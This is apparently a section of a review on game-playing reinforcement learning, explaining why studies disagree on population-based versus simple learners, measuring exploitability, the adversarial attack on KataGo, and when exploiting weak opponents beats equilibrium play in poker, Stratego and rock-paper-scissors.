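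### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between *FightLadder* and the re-evaluation by Rudolph and colleagues goes away when both are compared on exploitability. *FightLadder* appears to favour population-based methods because the league and PSRO won on Elo in Street Fighter, but no method there was clearly less exploitable than independent PPO. The re-evaluation, which appears to favour simple learners, measured exploitability directly, gave each method the same number of steps and tuned each one separately.

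The games also differ in what makes them hard. In small games with hidden moves, a player quickly finds every sensible action and the problem is how to mix them, which an entropy bonus (a reward for random actions) handles. In StarCraft the problem is finding the strategies at all, and the bonus helps little. Exploiters that start from imitated human play can find them, and this is the best case for a population. KataGo's ring weakness looks like the same type of failure, because the missing strategy was hard to find by chance but easy to carry out.

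No study has yet trained a well-tuned simple learner and a league with equal computing on a large game and then attacked both with equally strong exploiters. Such a test would need a lot of computing, since the attacks in the nine-round Go experiment took 18 times as much as the defence.

### Does superhuman play need an equilibrium?

One could argue that this matters little. KataGo beats any professional who plays normal Go, and the first adversary's method of getting it to pass would never come up in an ordinary game. An equilibrium strategy can also be a poor choice. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, the equilibrium strategy earns nothing on average, while always playing paper earns an average of 1/4 per game.

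Some designers aim for this extra profit. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to punish mistakes by training against a league of strong past versions, a buffer of older ones and a set of hand-written weak players. Its training assumes that weak opponents don't adapt. If they do, they can exploit the program's deviations from equilibrium, just as an opponent who switches to scissors wins 1 per game against a player who always plays paper.

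How much a weakness matters therefore depends on who the opponents are and how long they can study the program. If a frozen program is on a public server, opponents have unlimited attempts, and a winning strategy that one of them finds soon spreads to the others. A frozen program isn't always easy for a human to beat. For example, the Stratego program Ataraxos lost only one of its twenty games against Niemeijer. But KataGo had also looked unbeatable until someone trained an opponent specifically to beat it.
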